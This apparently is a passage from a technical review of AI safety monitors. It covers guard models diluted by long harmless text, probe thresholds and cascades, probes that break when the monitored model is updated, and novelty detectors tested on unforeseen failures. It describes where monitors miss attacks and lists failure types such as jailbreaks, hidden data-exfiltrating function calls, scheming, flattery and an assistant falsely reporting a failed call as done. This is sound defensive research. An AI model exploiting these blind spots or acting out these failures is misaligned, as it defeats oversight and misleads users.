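Guard models rely on attention too. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short unsafe texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guard models on them, counting strict and loose settings as separate models. Average recall fell from 76% to 25% as the total length rose from about 250 to 32,000 words.

This could have happened because the models handle long input badly or because the harmless text diluted the unsafe part. To test which, the researchers filled the same length with copies of the unsafe text. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution explains most of the loss. Attention measurements in six of the models also support dilution. The share of attention on the unsafe text dropped by a factor of three to five as harmless text accumulated, but it did not drop when the filler was more unsafe text. Program code is closer to Google's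 test than Wikipedia is, and using it as the filler still lowered recall in those six models by 35 points.

On the longer prompts, WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to almost zero, while that of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a larger model from OpenAI, fell from 84% to 69%. Guard models with similar scores on short text can therefore perform very differently on long text.

Chen and colleagues' simplest remedy splits a long text into pieces, checks each separately and flags the whole text if any piece looks unsafe. On six models, this raised average F1 from 65% to 82%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. The method amounts to taking a maximum over pieces, so it has the same trade-off as a maximum over tokens. Another remedy, which needs less compute, sharpens the attention of the few heads that focus most on unsafe text. It raised F1 to 76%.

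### A threshold chosen without long prompts

Kramár and colleagues deliberately chose thresholds on data unlike the test data. The validation set contained only short attacks and short harmless prompts. None of those harmless prompts concerned coding, whereas all the short ordinary prompts in the test set did. A probe could therefore do well only if both its ranking of prompts and its threshold carried over to the test data.

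For each probe they chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. Since the validation set contained no such security questions, the quantity to minimise was in effect

(50φ + 5m) / 55,

where φ is the false-positive rate and m is the share of attacks missed. Raising φ by one percentage point was worthwhile only if it lowered m by more than ten. Attacks are very rare, so even a low false-positive rate would affect far more innocent users than attackers. An occasional alarm on a security question seemed more acceptable.

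The weights affect the error rates considerably. The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it because the probes missed too many. With the old weight, the selected probe missed 10.0% of harmful long prompts and flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones. In the final version, those rates were 3.0% and 1.2%.

The paper also uses this weighted average to summarise test-set errors, reporting 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, although the paper states a weight of 5. With a weight of 5, they would be about 4.2% and 3.1%. The attention probe's error would be about 7.3%, still well above the selected probe's, so the main conclusion holds.

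Leaving long prompts out of validation makes the experiment more demanding, but an operator has no reason to do the same. Ordinary long traffic is easy to collect, and scoring it once takes much less compute than training on it. An operator could use it to find a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable at each length, which would probably have exposed the 82% before release.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

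Even the selected probe would raise too many false alarms to be used alone. If one long prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 1.2% would give a precision of about 0.8%, or more than 100 false alarms for each attack it caught. Companies therefore put such probes in front of a detector that uses more compute, an arrangement called a cascade.

Google's cascade trusts the probe at very low and very high scores and asks Gemini about the rest, so it needs two thresholds. To choose the thresholds, the researchers start from a system that sends every prompt to the language model, then let the probe decide more and more of the cases at the two ends of its scale. Handing it the k lowest-scoring prompts changes the total error by

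L(k) = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ(probe) − ℓᵢ(language model)),

where ℓᵢ is the weighted loss on prompt i and the sum covers those k prompts. A similar sum applies at the top of the scale. Each step takes whichever end adds less error per call saved. The added error can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong, and this is how a cascade can do better than either part alone.

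A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage had a lower test error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The lowest error came from sending about 8% of prompts to Flash. The researchers found these results by trying many thresholds on the test data, so they are somewhat optimistic. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level.

Anthropic's system sends traffic to a fine-tuned classifier only when the probe's score is high. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combined the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The system flagged 0.05% of queries and used about 40 times less compute than an earlier one that ran a large classifier on every conversation. Combining the scores helps because the two detectors make different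 mistakes. Their scores on attack attempts were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit when they sent the cases nearest the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. Even a one-billion-parameter model that was weaker than the probe on its own improved the results.

A cascade cannot catch an attack that its first stage confidently accepts. A mean probe in front of Gemini would let through most of the harmful long prompts because it scores them just like ordinary code. The second stage can also miss more attacks when prompts are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones. Newer and larger models are affected too. *Classifier context rot* found in 2026 that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions by coding agents 2 to 30 times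 as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

### Other shifts and wide error bars

No design was best on every kind of test data. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. The running-average probe missed only 5% of these attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 11% for the selected probe. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the attacks and flagged 20% of the harmless conversations. Every detector in the study was weak on deliberately disguised requests.

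Two things may explain the trouble with conversations. The training set contained only 41 attacks of this kind, and a ten-token window suits harm concentrated in one short passage, as it always was in the long test prompts. When the intent becomes clear only from several messages together, each window may look harmless, although activations carry some information forward from earlier text. Rolling means therefore solve the problem of a short harmful request in a long prompt, but long inputs can differ from short ones in other ways.

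The differences among the leading probes are also uncertain. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. That run often did much worse on the test data than another run would have. To see how much luck mattered, they resampled the runs and repeated the selection. The selected design beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of these repetitions, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design in only 51%. The confidence intervals for most of the cascades also overlapped.

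Those intervals reflect variation between training runs and the limited number of test prompts. They do not account for possible differences between real long prompts and the synthetic ones, which all consisted of a request and recalled code. A long legal file or months of chat history could produce high-scoring windows at a different rate, and an operator would have to measure that rate before relying on the 1.2%. The probes would also need rechecking whenever Google changed Gemini, because they read its activations.

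## Monitors left unchanged when the monitored model is updated

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version of one network. When an airline moves its assistant to a newer release, the activations change, but the old probe still applies the same weights to them. Obeso and colleagues' hallucination probes avoided this problem because they always read activations from the network they were trained on, whichever model wrote the text. The usual solution is to train a new probe for each release, which, as *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) notes, requires new labels every time. An operator who wants to avoid collecting new labels needs to know how far an update moves the activations and in which directions.

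### A dividing line in two dimensions

Suppose a network has only two activations, h₁ and h₂, which average (−2, 0) for correct replies and (2, 0) for wrong ones. Within each group, h₁ has a standard deviation of 1, and h₂ has a standard deviation of 10 because it varies with something unrelated to correctness, such as the topic. A probe that flags replies with h₁ above 0 has an AUROC of 0.998.

Now suppose fine-tuning rotates all the points by 30°. A wrong reply at (2, 10) moves to about (−3.3, 9.7), and the old probe misses it. A correct reply at (−2, −10) moves to about (3.3, −9.7), and the probe incorrectly flags it. The probe's AUROC falls to 0.69, although the network has lost no information. Rotating the dividing line by the same 30° would restore the AUROC to 0.998.

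Most of the drop in AUROC comes from variation in topic. If h₂ also had a standard deviation of 1, the same rotation would lower AUROC only to 0.993. A rotation is harmful when it brings a lot of unrelated variation into the direction the probe reads. Movement at right angles to that direction doesn't affect the score.

A network can change its activations this way without changing its behaviour. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, two models with identical output scores have final-layer activations related by an invertible map, h′ = Ah + c. If a probe on the first model has weights w, the probe that gives the same scores on the second has weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Fine-tuning starts from the old network, so A is probably often close to the identity, which would explain why old probes work at all after an update.

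### Quantisation and fine-tuning

In June 2026, Duan published a test of frozen probes that covered 2,520 cases across two open models, four monitors and twelve kinds of update. The monitors were designed to detect personal data, harmful requests, refusals and high-stakes conversations.

Some of the updates were quantisation, which means storing the network's weights at lower precision to save memory. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices,

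W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An addition this small can still change the activations substantially.

AUROC dropped by 0.05 or more in about 2% of the quantisation cases and in 43–54% of the fine-tuning cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning also made about one monitor in seven unusable, while quantisation made none unusable in 840 cases. Duan attributes this to developers designing quantisation to preserve what the network computes, a constraint that fine-tuning lacks. The two can also interact, since a common 4-bit quantisation did little harm alone, but QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a quantised model, was especially damaging.

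The share of large drops ranged from 8% for the refusal monitor to 57% for the personal-data monitor. The personal-data monitor had to distinguish texts that differed only in details such as a phone number. Duan suggests that such details occupy directions in which activations vary little, like h₁ in the example, and that fine-tuning displaces these details more easily than broad themes such as harmfulness. Some of the updates also trained the models to handle personal data differently, which may have contributed to the drops. But the refusal monitor's stability shows that retraining a behaviour does not always disable its monitor.

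How much performance a monitor loses also depends on the position of the activations it reads. In a small comparison of 12 cases, a monitor that read the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, and one that read the prompt lost 0.030. Laubrock (2026) likewise found in *Represented but misread* that probes carried over between base and post-trained models better at input text positions than at the position where the answer forms.

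Duan also tried to predict the drops before testing the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and measures of how the old activations were arranged. For kinds of update left out of their training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.63 for a table of past averages. The advantage was much smaller for an unseen model (0.67 against 0.64), but the predictors had little to learn from because the study included only two models. An operator with many probes could use such predictions to decide which to recheck first, but they are too imprecise to replace rechecking.

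### Moved or lost

A drop in AUROC can mean that the information has moved or that it has disappeared. Training a new probe on the updated model is one way to tell which. In 42 of Duan's cases, this recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still there.

Realignment tests the same thing without new labels. The operator runs a set of unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, which gives pairs of activations hᵢ (old) and h′ᵢ (new), and fits a matrix A that maps the new ones back to the old. A standard way to do this is to minimise

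Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − Ah′ᵢ‖².

The old probe then computes the score w·(Ah′) + b. In the two-dimensional example, A rotates the points back by 30°. The method adds no computation at run time for a linear probe, because w·(Ah′) equals (Aᵀw)·h′ and the operator can store Aᵀw as the new weights.

Duan applied realignment to 216 cases. The monitor needed repair in 111 of them, including 51 of the 54 personal-data cases but only 9 of the 54 refusal cases, and realignment repaired all 111. The criterion was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC or bring AUROC above 0.70. But the personal-data monitor's AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Matrices fitted to shuffled pairs of old and new activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on matching the activations for each prompt.

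Updating a model can stretch or skew its representation space as well as rotate it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) continued training small models and found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. A map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored them completely, and did the same between models trained from different random starting points. A map limited to rotations recovered about half the loss. Recovering the rest required stretching or skewing the space along about 16 to 64 directions.

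Further training can also make information harder to recover from a model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each stage recovered only about half the loss, with the score still falling to 0.792. In a more extreme case, Dingeto found that training a model to make its activations easier to reconstruct from a text description erased details, so that even new probes could not find them.

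When a probe fails after a model update, the new weights may not be the cause. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) kept the model fixed and changed its prompt. A probe that scored 0.77–0.83 under the original prompt scored 0.16–0.73 under adapted prompts, and padding of the same length lowered scores similarly. A new release often comes with a new system prompt or chat format, so an operator should test the effects of those changes separately from the effect of the new weights.

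Duan's results come from small open models and linear probes, and the high-stakes data were synthetic. An updated assistant also makes different mistakes, so a realigned error detector can recover its old performance and still miss a kind of mistake that only the new version makes.

### Good ranking at the wrong threshold

Probes sometimes rank prompts about as well after a large model update as before it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model trained on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe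 prompts with similar wording.

If the two groups formed round clouds, a rotation by θ would leave the probe with a fraction cos θ of the distance between them, or 82–86% for the reasoning models. The probes kept 88–98%, which suggests that part of the movement was in directions that do not affect their output. The angle predicted the change in AUROC poorly, so Tsatsos recommends testing the probe directly.

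The threshold was less stable. On another dataset, the original probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and 38–68% when used on the reasoning models.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran 18 tests on public model updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed after the update. When Mistral-7B went from its base version to its chat version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, because harmful prompts scored higher too. AUROC barely changed, going from 0.917 to 0.911. When a probe trained on one chat version of Mistral was applied to the next, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its former level, and recall fell from 74% to 37%.

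The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group, which were mostly moves from a base model to a chat model. In the second group, mostly updates to models that were already chat models, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. All 18 tests would have met Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC.

A strict threshold is sensitive because it lies in the tail of the scores. If harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate is

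φ = 1 − Φ((τ − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives 1%. If an update raises the mean by 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the rate becomes 6.4%. Shire and Kim used this formula to look for trouble after an update, estimating μ and σ from stored harmless prompts. Across the layers they tested in the first group, it caught 92% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved and passed 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 2%.

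Running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This needs no new labels, though measuring recall still requires labelled harmful prompts. When the probe was realigned with one standard fitting method, the rate stayed off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case, so an operator who realigns a probe should still reset its threshold afterwards.

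### Comparing activations with fixed examples

Realignment needs a new map for each pair of models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, instead describe an activation by its position relative to a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. With anchors a₁ to aₖ, the probe's input is

r(x) = [θ(h(x), h(a₁)), …, θ(h(x), h(aₖ))],

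where θ is the angle between two activation vectors. Each model computes its own activations for the same anchors. With 300 anchors, r(x) always has 300 numbers, even if the models have different sizes. Their main version joins the activations from all layers before measuring the angles, so nobody has to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another.

A rotation leaves angles unchanged, so the dividing line in the two-dimensional example would still work if it used angles to anchors. Stretching changes angles, and Dingeto's results suggest that real models also differ by stretching. A probe therefore has to be tested to find out whether it carries over.

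Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one model and applied them to others without labels from the new model. They chose the source model by how well its probe worked on the other models for which they had labels. The mean AUROCs were:

| Test data | Same model and data | New model | New model and new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (unsafe replies) | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.796, trained on Toxic-chat |
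| Toxic-chat (unsafe replies) | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.651, trained on BeaverTails |
| MATH (solution will be correct) | 0.818 | 0.780 | – |
| GSM8K (solution will be correct) | – | – | 0.705, trained on MATH |

Ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance on trivia questions, even though the two networks have the same dimensions, so the anchors help. On MATH, the moved probe with anchors did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the new model (0.779).

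The results are more mixed when the data also change. The GSM8K score of 0.705 is better than the 0.630 of an ordinary MATH probe that stayed on its own model, but the probe moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat lost most of its skill. Toxic-chat's real conversations lay further from the anchors than the curated BeaverTails prompts did, so the anchors may have described them poorly.

Some probes failed even when the data stayed the same. On GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on other models to detect correct MATH solutions had an AUROC of 0.524, while one trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.787. The first probe therefore missed information that was available in the new model. An operator without labels from the new model would have no direct way to notice this failure.

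Lee and Kondor align only the directions that a set of probes can read. They moved safety probes from a Qwen model to Mistral-7B without new labels, and the transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97.

Anchored probes also lost less AUROC than ordinary probes when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on as few as 256 examples about refusals. On XSTest, ordinary probes lost 0.08–0.10 on the smaller model and 0.05–0.08 on the larger one, while anchored probes lost 0.03–0.04 on the smaller and at most about 0.01 on the larger. Tsatsos had found almost no loss for ordinary probes on the same prompts after much heavier training. Training on refusals may disturb the activations a harmfulness probe uses more than general training does, but the different results could also come from how the two studies chose layers.

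The anchors may not explain the improvement. In this test, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' old activations, so a rotation would not have cancelled out. Recomputing those activations with the updated model would have cancelled the rotation, but it gave no consistent benefit. The successful probe also combined six layers, while the figures for ordinary probes are averages over six single-layer probes. On the larger model, single-layer anchored probes mostly did worse than ordinary ones. Combining layers may therefore account for much of the advantage, and an ordinary probe trained on all six layers would be a fairer comparison.

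### Different numbers from the same weights

Activations can change even when nobody updates the model. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the processor handles at once.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three models with different batch sizes and numerical precisions and compared each probe's verdicts on the same examples. The probes classified film reviews and detected spam. Changing these settings changed 0.076% of verdicts when the probe read the last token of the prompt and 2.8% when it read the twentieth token of the model's reply.

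Most of that increase came from changes in the text. When two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and the replies diverge from there. With a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size made the two runs diverge by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Across all the comparisons, 12.9% of the verdicts at that token changed where the texts had diverged, compared with 0.15% where they had not.

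Most of these changes don't show up in average accuracy because gains and losses cancel out. If each run correctly flags one message that the other misses, both have the same accuracy even though two verdicts differ. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 percentage points, while the share of verdicts that changed was about nine times as large. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts case by case.

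One remedy for a monitor that reads replies is to use software that gives the same results at any batch size. Another is to run the finished reply through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe. This makes the verdict on a given text repeatable, but the assistant may still write a different reply next time. Khatri found no changed verdicts at 32-bit precision when only the batch size varied, but the batches had at most 16 examples and the tasks were fairly easy. A safety monitor with a strict threshold and more borderline cases would probably change its verdict more often.

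## Adding a novelty detector to a guard model

Most of the remedies so far depend on data from the new setting, which a company cannot collect for a kind of failure nobody has anticipated. A novelty detector needs no examples of the failure, because it flags any conversation that differs enough from its training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), to test whether adding a novelty detector helps a guard model catch unforeseen failures.

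### Seven failures left out of training

Commercial guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar failures, because their developers may have trained them on any failure that is publicly known. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from a public collection, had a language model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another model judge how harmful each reply was. They then tested the guard models on seven kinds of failure that they had left out:

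- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, for example by writing a harmful request in a simple cipher;
- false reports about function calls, which are an assistant's requests to outside software;
- hidden function calls, such as emailing a user's data to someone else while checking whether 17 is prime;
- program code with security flaws;
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a plan to harm the user unnoticed;
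- extreme flattery;
- controlling advice, which subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour.

To check for leaks, a prompted judge searched samples of the guard model's training conversations for each of the seven kinds of failure. It flagged controlling advice in 7.8% of them and each of the other six kinds in 0.3–2.9%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to judge errors. However, the guard model also caught controlling advice far more easily than the other six, so it may be less novel than they are.

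One test conversation closely resembles the airline's phantom refund. The assistant calls a function to add "buy groceries" to a user's to-do list. The call fails, but the assistant says the task has been added. Feng and colleagues explain that every function call in training succeeded and was labeled "safe", so the guard model treats function calls as safe and passes the false report. A novelty detector should flag it, because a failed call is unlike anything in training.

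### Four ways to measure novelty

The simplest of the four methods trains five guard models instead of one and uses their highest score. The models should disagree more on unfamiliar conversations, which would raise the highest score. Another method gives a set of written principles to a model fine-tuned only to follow general instructions. The model rates how well a conversation complies with the principles, or how certain it is of its judgement.

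The third method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict safe conversations, so an unfamiliar conversation should have a higher perplexity.

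Perplexity averages over tokens, so it dilutes a signal confined to a few of them, as Google's mean probe does. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. If five of those tokens reveal a false report and have a probability of 0.001 each, perplexity rises to only 2.13. If 100 of them are flattery with a probability of 0.1 each, it rises to 2.76. Feng and colleagues found this pattern in sample conversations. The model gave low probabilities to many of the flattering words but to few of the tokens in a false function report.

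The fourth method measures how far a conversation's activations h lie from those of safe conversations. If the safe activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance is

D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ).

Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary distance by accounting for how much the activations usually vary and which of them vary together. Suppose one activation is high when the assistant announces success and another is high when a function returns a success result. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the assistant usually announces success when it has occurred. A truthful announcement at (2, 2) and a false one at (2, −2) are both at an ordinary distance of 2.8 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the second combination almost never occurs in safe conversations.

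### Combining the scores

Feng and colleagues add the two scores,

S = S_guard + λ S_novelty,

and set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations score above it. They choose the largest λ that does not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations at this threshold. The choice uses none of the seven held-out kinds of failure, so the test remains fair.

Their stated idea was to flag a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar, but a weighted sum sets a stricter condition for flagging. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. A conversation that the guard model scores at −2 needs a distance above 70 to be flagged, while one that it confidently scores as safe, at −6, needs a distance above 110. A confidently wrong guard model can therefore cancel out a fairly high novelty score.

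### Recall on each kind of failure

These are the recall figures for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters:

| Kind of failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False function reports | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
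| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Reported average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's main result is a rise in average recall from 39% to 45%, but these averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven held-out kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2% with both novelty detectors. This gain is slightly larger, but the monitor still misses about 61% of the unfamiliar failures.

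Nearly all the improvement comes from jailbreaks, scheming, flattery and controlling advice, where average recall rises from 54% to 68%. On the two function-call failures and insecure code, average recall stays at about 1%, roughly the rate at which the monitor flags familiar safe conversations. The novelty detectors therefore make little difference to the kind of failure that Feng and colleagues use to illustrate the method. Distance alone does best on it, with 2.7% recall.

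The other two methods helped less. The five guard models gave very similar scores, and taking the highest one lowered the reported average to 37.1%. The instruction-tuned model's compliance rating caught 18.2% on its own, because the model rated a few safe conversations very badly, which forced a strict threshold. Adding its certainty rating to the guard model's score raised the average to 41.2%.

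The gain also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. Adding distance raised the reported average from 33.7% to 34.9% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and from 44.1% to 56.3% at a rate of 2%. These figures are approximate, since at a rate of 1% the same set of results gives 43.1%, while the main results give 44.8%.

Feng and colleagues also report that a small guard model with novelty detectors can match one about 20 times larger without them. The guard model built on Qwen2.5 1.5B had an average recall of 36.7% with both detectors, compared with 36.0% for the one built on Qwen2.5 32B without them. The smaller model was better at detecting jailbreaks and scheming, and the larger one at detecting controlling advice. The result did not hold for the Gemma models. The 2-billion-parameter guard model reached 34.8% with both detectors, while the 27-billion-parameter one reached 40.4%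 without them.

### Why the distance missed false reports

In the two-dimensional example, the false report stood out clearly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe two reasons why it might not in a real network. One is that a classifier may not represent differences that its task doesn't require. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs. A guard model trained on chat may likewise not represent whether a function returned an error.

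The other reason is that the distance counts every direction in activation space, including those irrelevant to the failure. Suppose a network has 3,600 normally distributed activations. An ordinary conversation has a distance of about 60, which is within the range of 50 to 100 that Feng and colleagues give as typical. If the only unusual thing about a false report is the pair of activations at (2, −2), its distance rises to about 60.6, which is a smaller change than the normal variation between ordinary conversations.

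Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most relevant directions raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the relevant directions differed between kinds of unfamiliar image, so nobody can select them in advance for an unforeseen failure. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) partly solve this problem in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They convert activations into sparse-autoencoder features, group similar safe texts, and measure distance only along features that are often active in safe text. On Llama 3 8B, this raised AUROC from 0.913 to 0.937. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples still did better, at 0.972.

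Labelled examples of related failures also helped more than novelty detection in MOOD. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven held-out kinds of failure and tested them on the seventh. Average recall was about 52%, compared with 39% for the original guard model with both novelty detectors. Recall on false function reports was 30.7%, but training on hidden function calls alone gave 28.4%, so much of the gain came from the similarity between these two kinds. Recall on insecure code stayed at 1.9%, so even varied training failures can leave gaps.

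### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The 1% limit on false alarms applies only to familiar safe conversations. To test harmless but unfamiliar inputs, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding distance raised it to 98.4%. If 1% of a company's safe traffic were in Swahili, the overall false-alarm rate of the monitor with distance would nearly double. Monitors trained only on healthy agent runs, such as Dubey's, have the same weakness when the agent changes.

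Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the distance lowered the rate to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. So few examples can have a large effect because distant points inflate the covariance estimate. If 10,000 conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and 20 new ones lie 50 units from the mean, the standard deviation rises to about 2.4. The new conversations' distance, measured in standard deviations, then falls from 50 to about 20.

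The same stretching makes the detector less likely to flag anything else in that direction, including harmful conversations in Swahili. Feng and colleagues did not report recall on such conversations. An operator would also have to notice each new kind of harmless traffic and confirm that it is safe before adding it.

### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Guérin and colleagues object to any use of novelty detection as a substitute for error detection. In the brightness test described at the start, the network labels an unaltered picture of a frog a ship but correctly labels a heavily brightened picture of a cat. A perfect novelty detector would be wrong about both pictures, because it would accept the frog and reject the cat.

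They measured the consequences by simulating such a perfect detector in 54 tests. In 18 of these, the unfamiliar pictures showed things for which the network had no label, so its answers to them were always wrong. That should favour novelty detection, but in most of these 18 tests the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of all errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar pictures. It missed more when the unfamiliar pictures were altered versions of familiar ones.

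Guérin and colleagues also found that the monitor that was best at detecting novelty was not always best at detecting errors. They therefore recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this standard. One network in the Guérin study misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training pictures, and a monitor that learns what is normal from all 50,000 will treat those mistakes as normal. Across the 54 tests, removing misclassified pictures raised one monitor's average recall from 0.75 to 0.77.

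*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar example in language models, a safety filter that scores prompts only by how much they differ from the roughly 40,000 safe prompts it was trained on. Two versions had AUROCs of about 0.99 on a collection of offensive messages, but only 0.58 and 0.68 on XSTest, whose unsafe prompts are worded like safe ones. DuoGuard, a guard model trained on harmful examples, scored 0.84 on XSTest. The 0.99 scores may overstate how well the filter recognises harm. The safe prompts came from collections of instructions to assistants and the offensive messages came from elsewhere, so the filter could separate them by style alone. Testing it on harmless messages from the same source as the offensive ones would show whether it does.

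A model can also misbehave without producing unusual activations. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that activation-based detectors did not reliably flag clearly anomalous behaviour in a Llama model. Two methods more elaborate than Mahalanobis distance performed about as well as it did.

Perplexity can fail even as a measure of novelty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC articles, then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The perplexity of the summaries detected the unfamiliar articles with an AUROC of 0.424, worse than guessing, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944. The results support combining perplexity with a novelty score, because perplexity was still a reasonable guide to the quality of summaries of familiar articles, but the combination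 worked much better than perplexity alone on unfamiliar ones.

### How far the combination answers the objection

MOOD meets the standard that Guérin and colleagues set, since it counts the failures a monitor catches rather than the unfamiliar conversations it recognises. Combining a guard model with a novelty detector also answers part of their objection, because a guard model trained on labelled failures can catch familiar errors that a novelty detector alone would tend to accept. As they would predict, adding the novelty detector raises recall on familiar unsafe conversations only from 90.8% to 91.1%.

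The combination does much less to separate unfamiliar failures from unfamiliar successes, as the Swahili results show. The to-do list example has the same problem. The novelty detector is supposed to flag it because the training data contains no function errors, but the assistant's failure is the false report. The conversation would also have been unlike the training data if the assistant had reported the error honestly. Only a detector that represents the mismatch between the error and the reply could distinguish the false report from an honest one. MOOD contains no matching set of honest reports, so its results cannot show whether any of the detectors does this.

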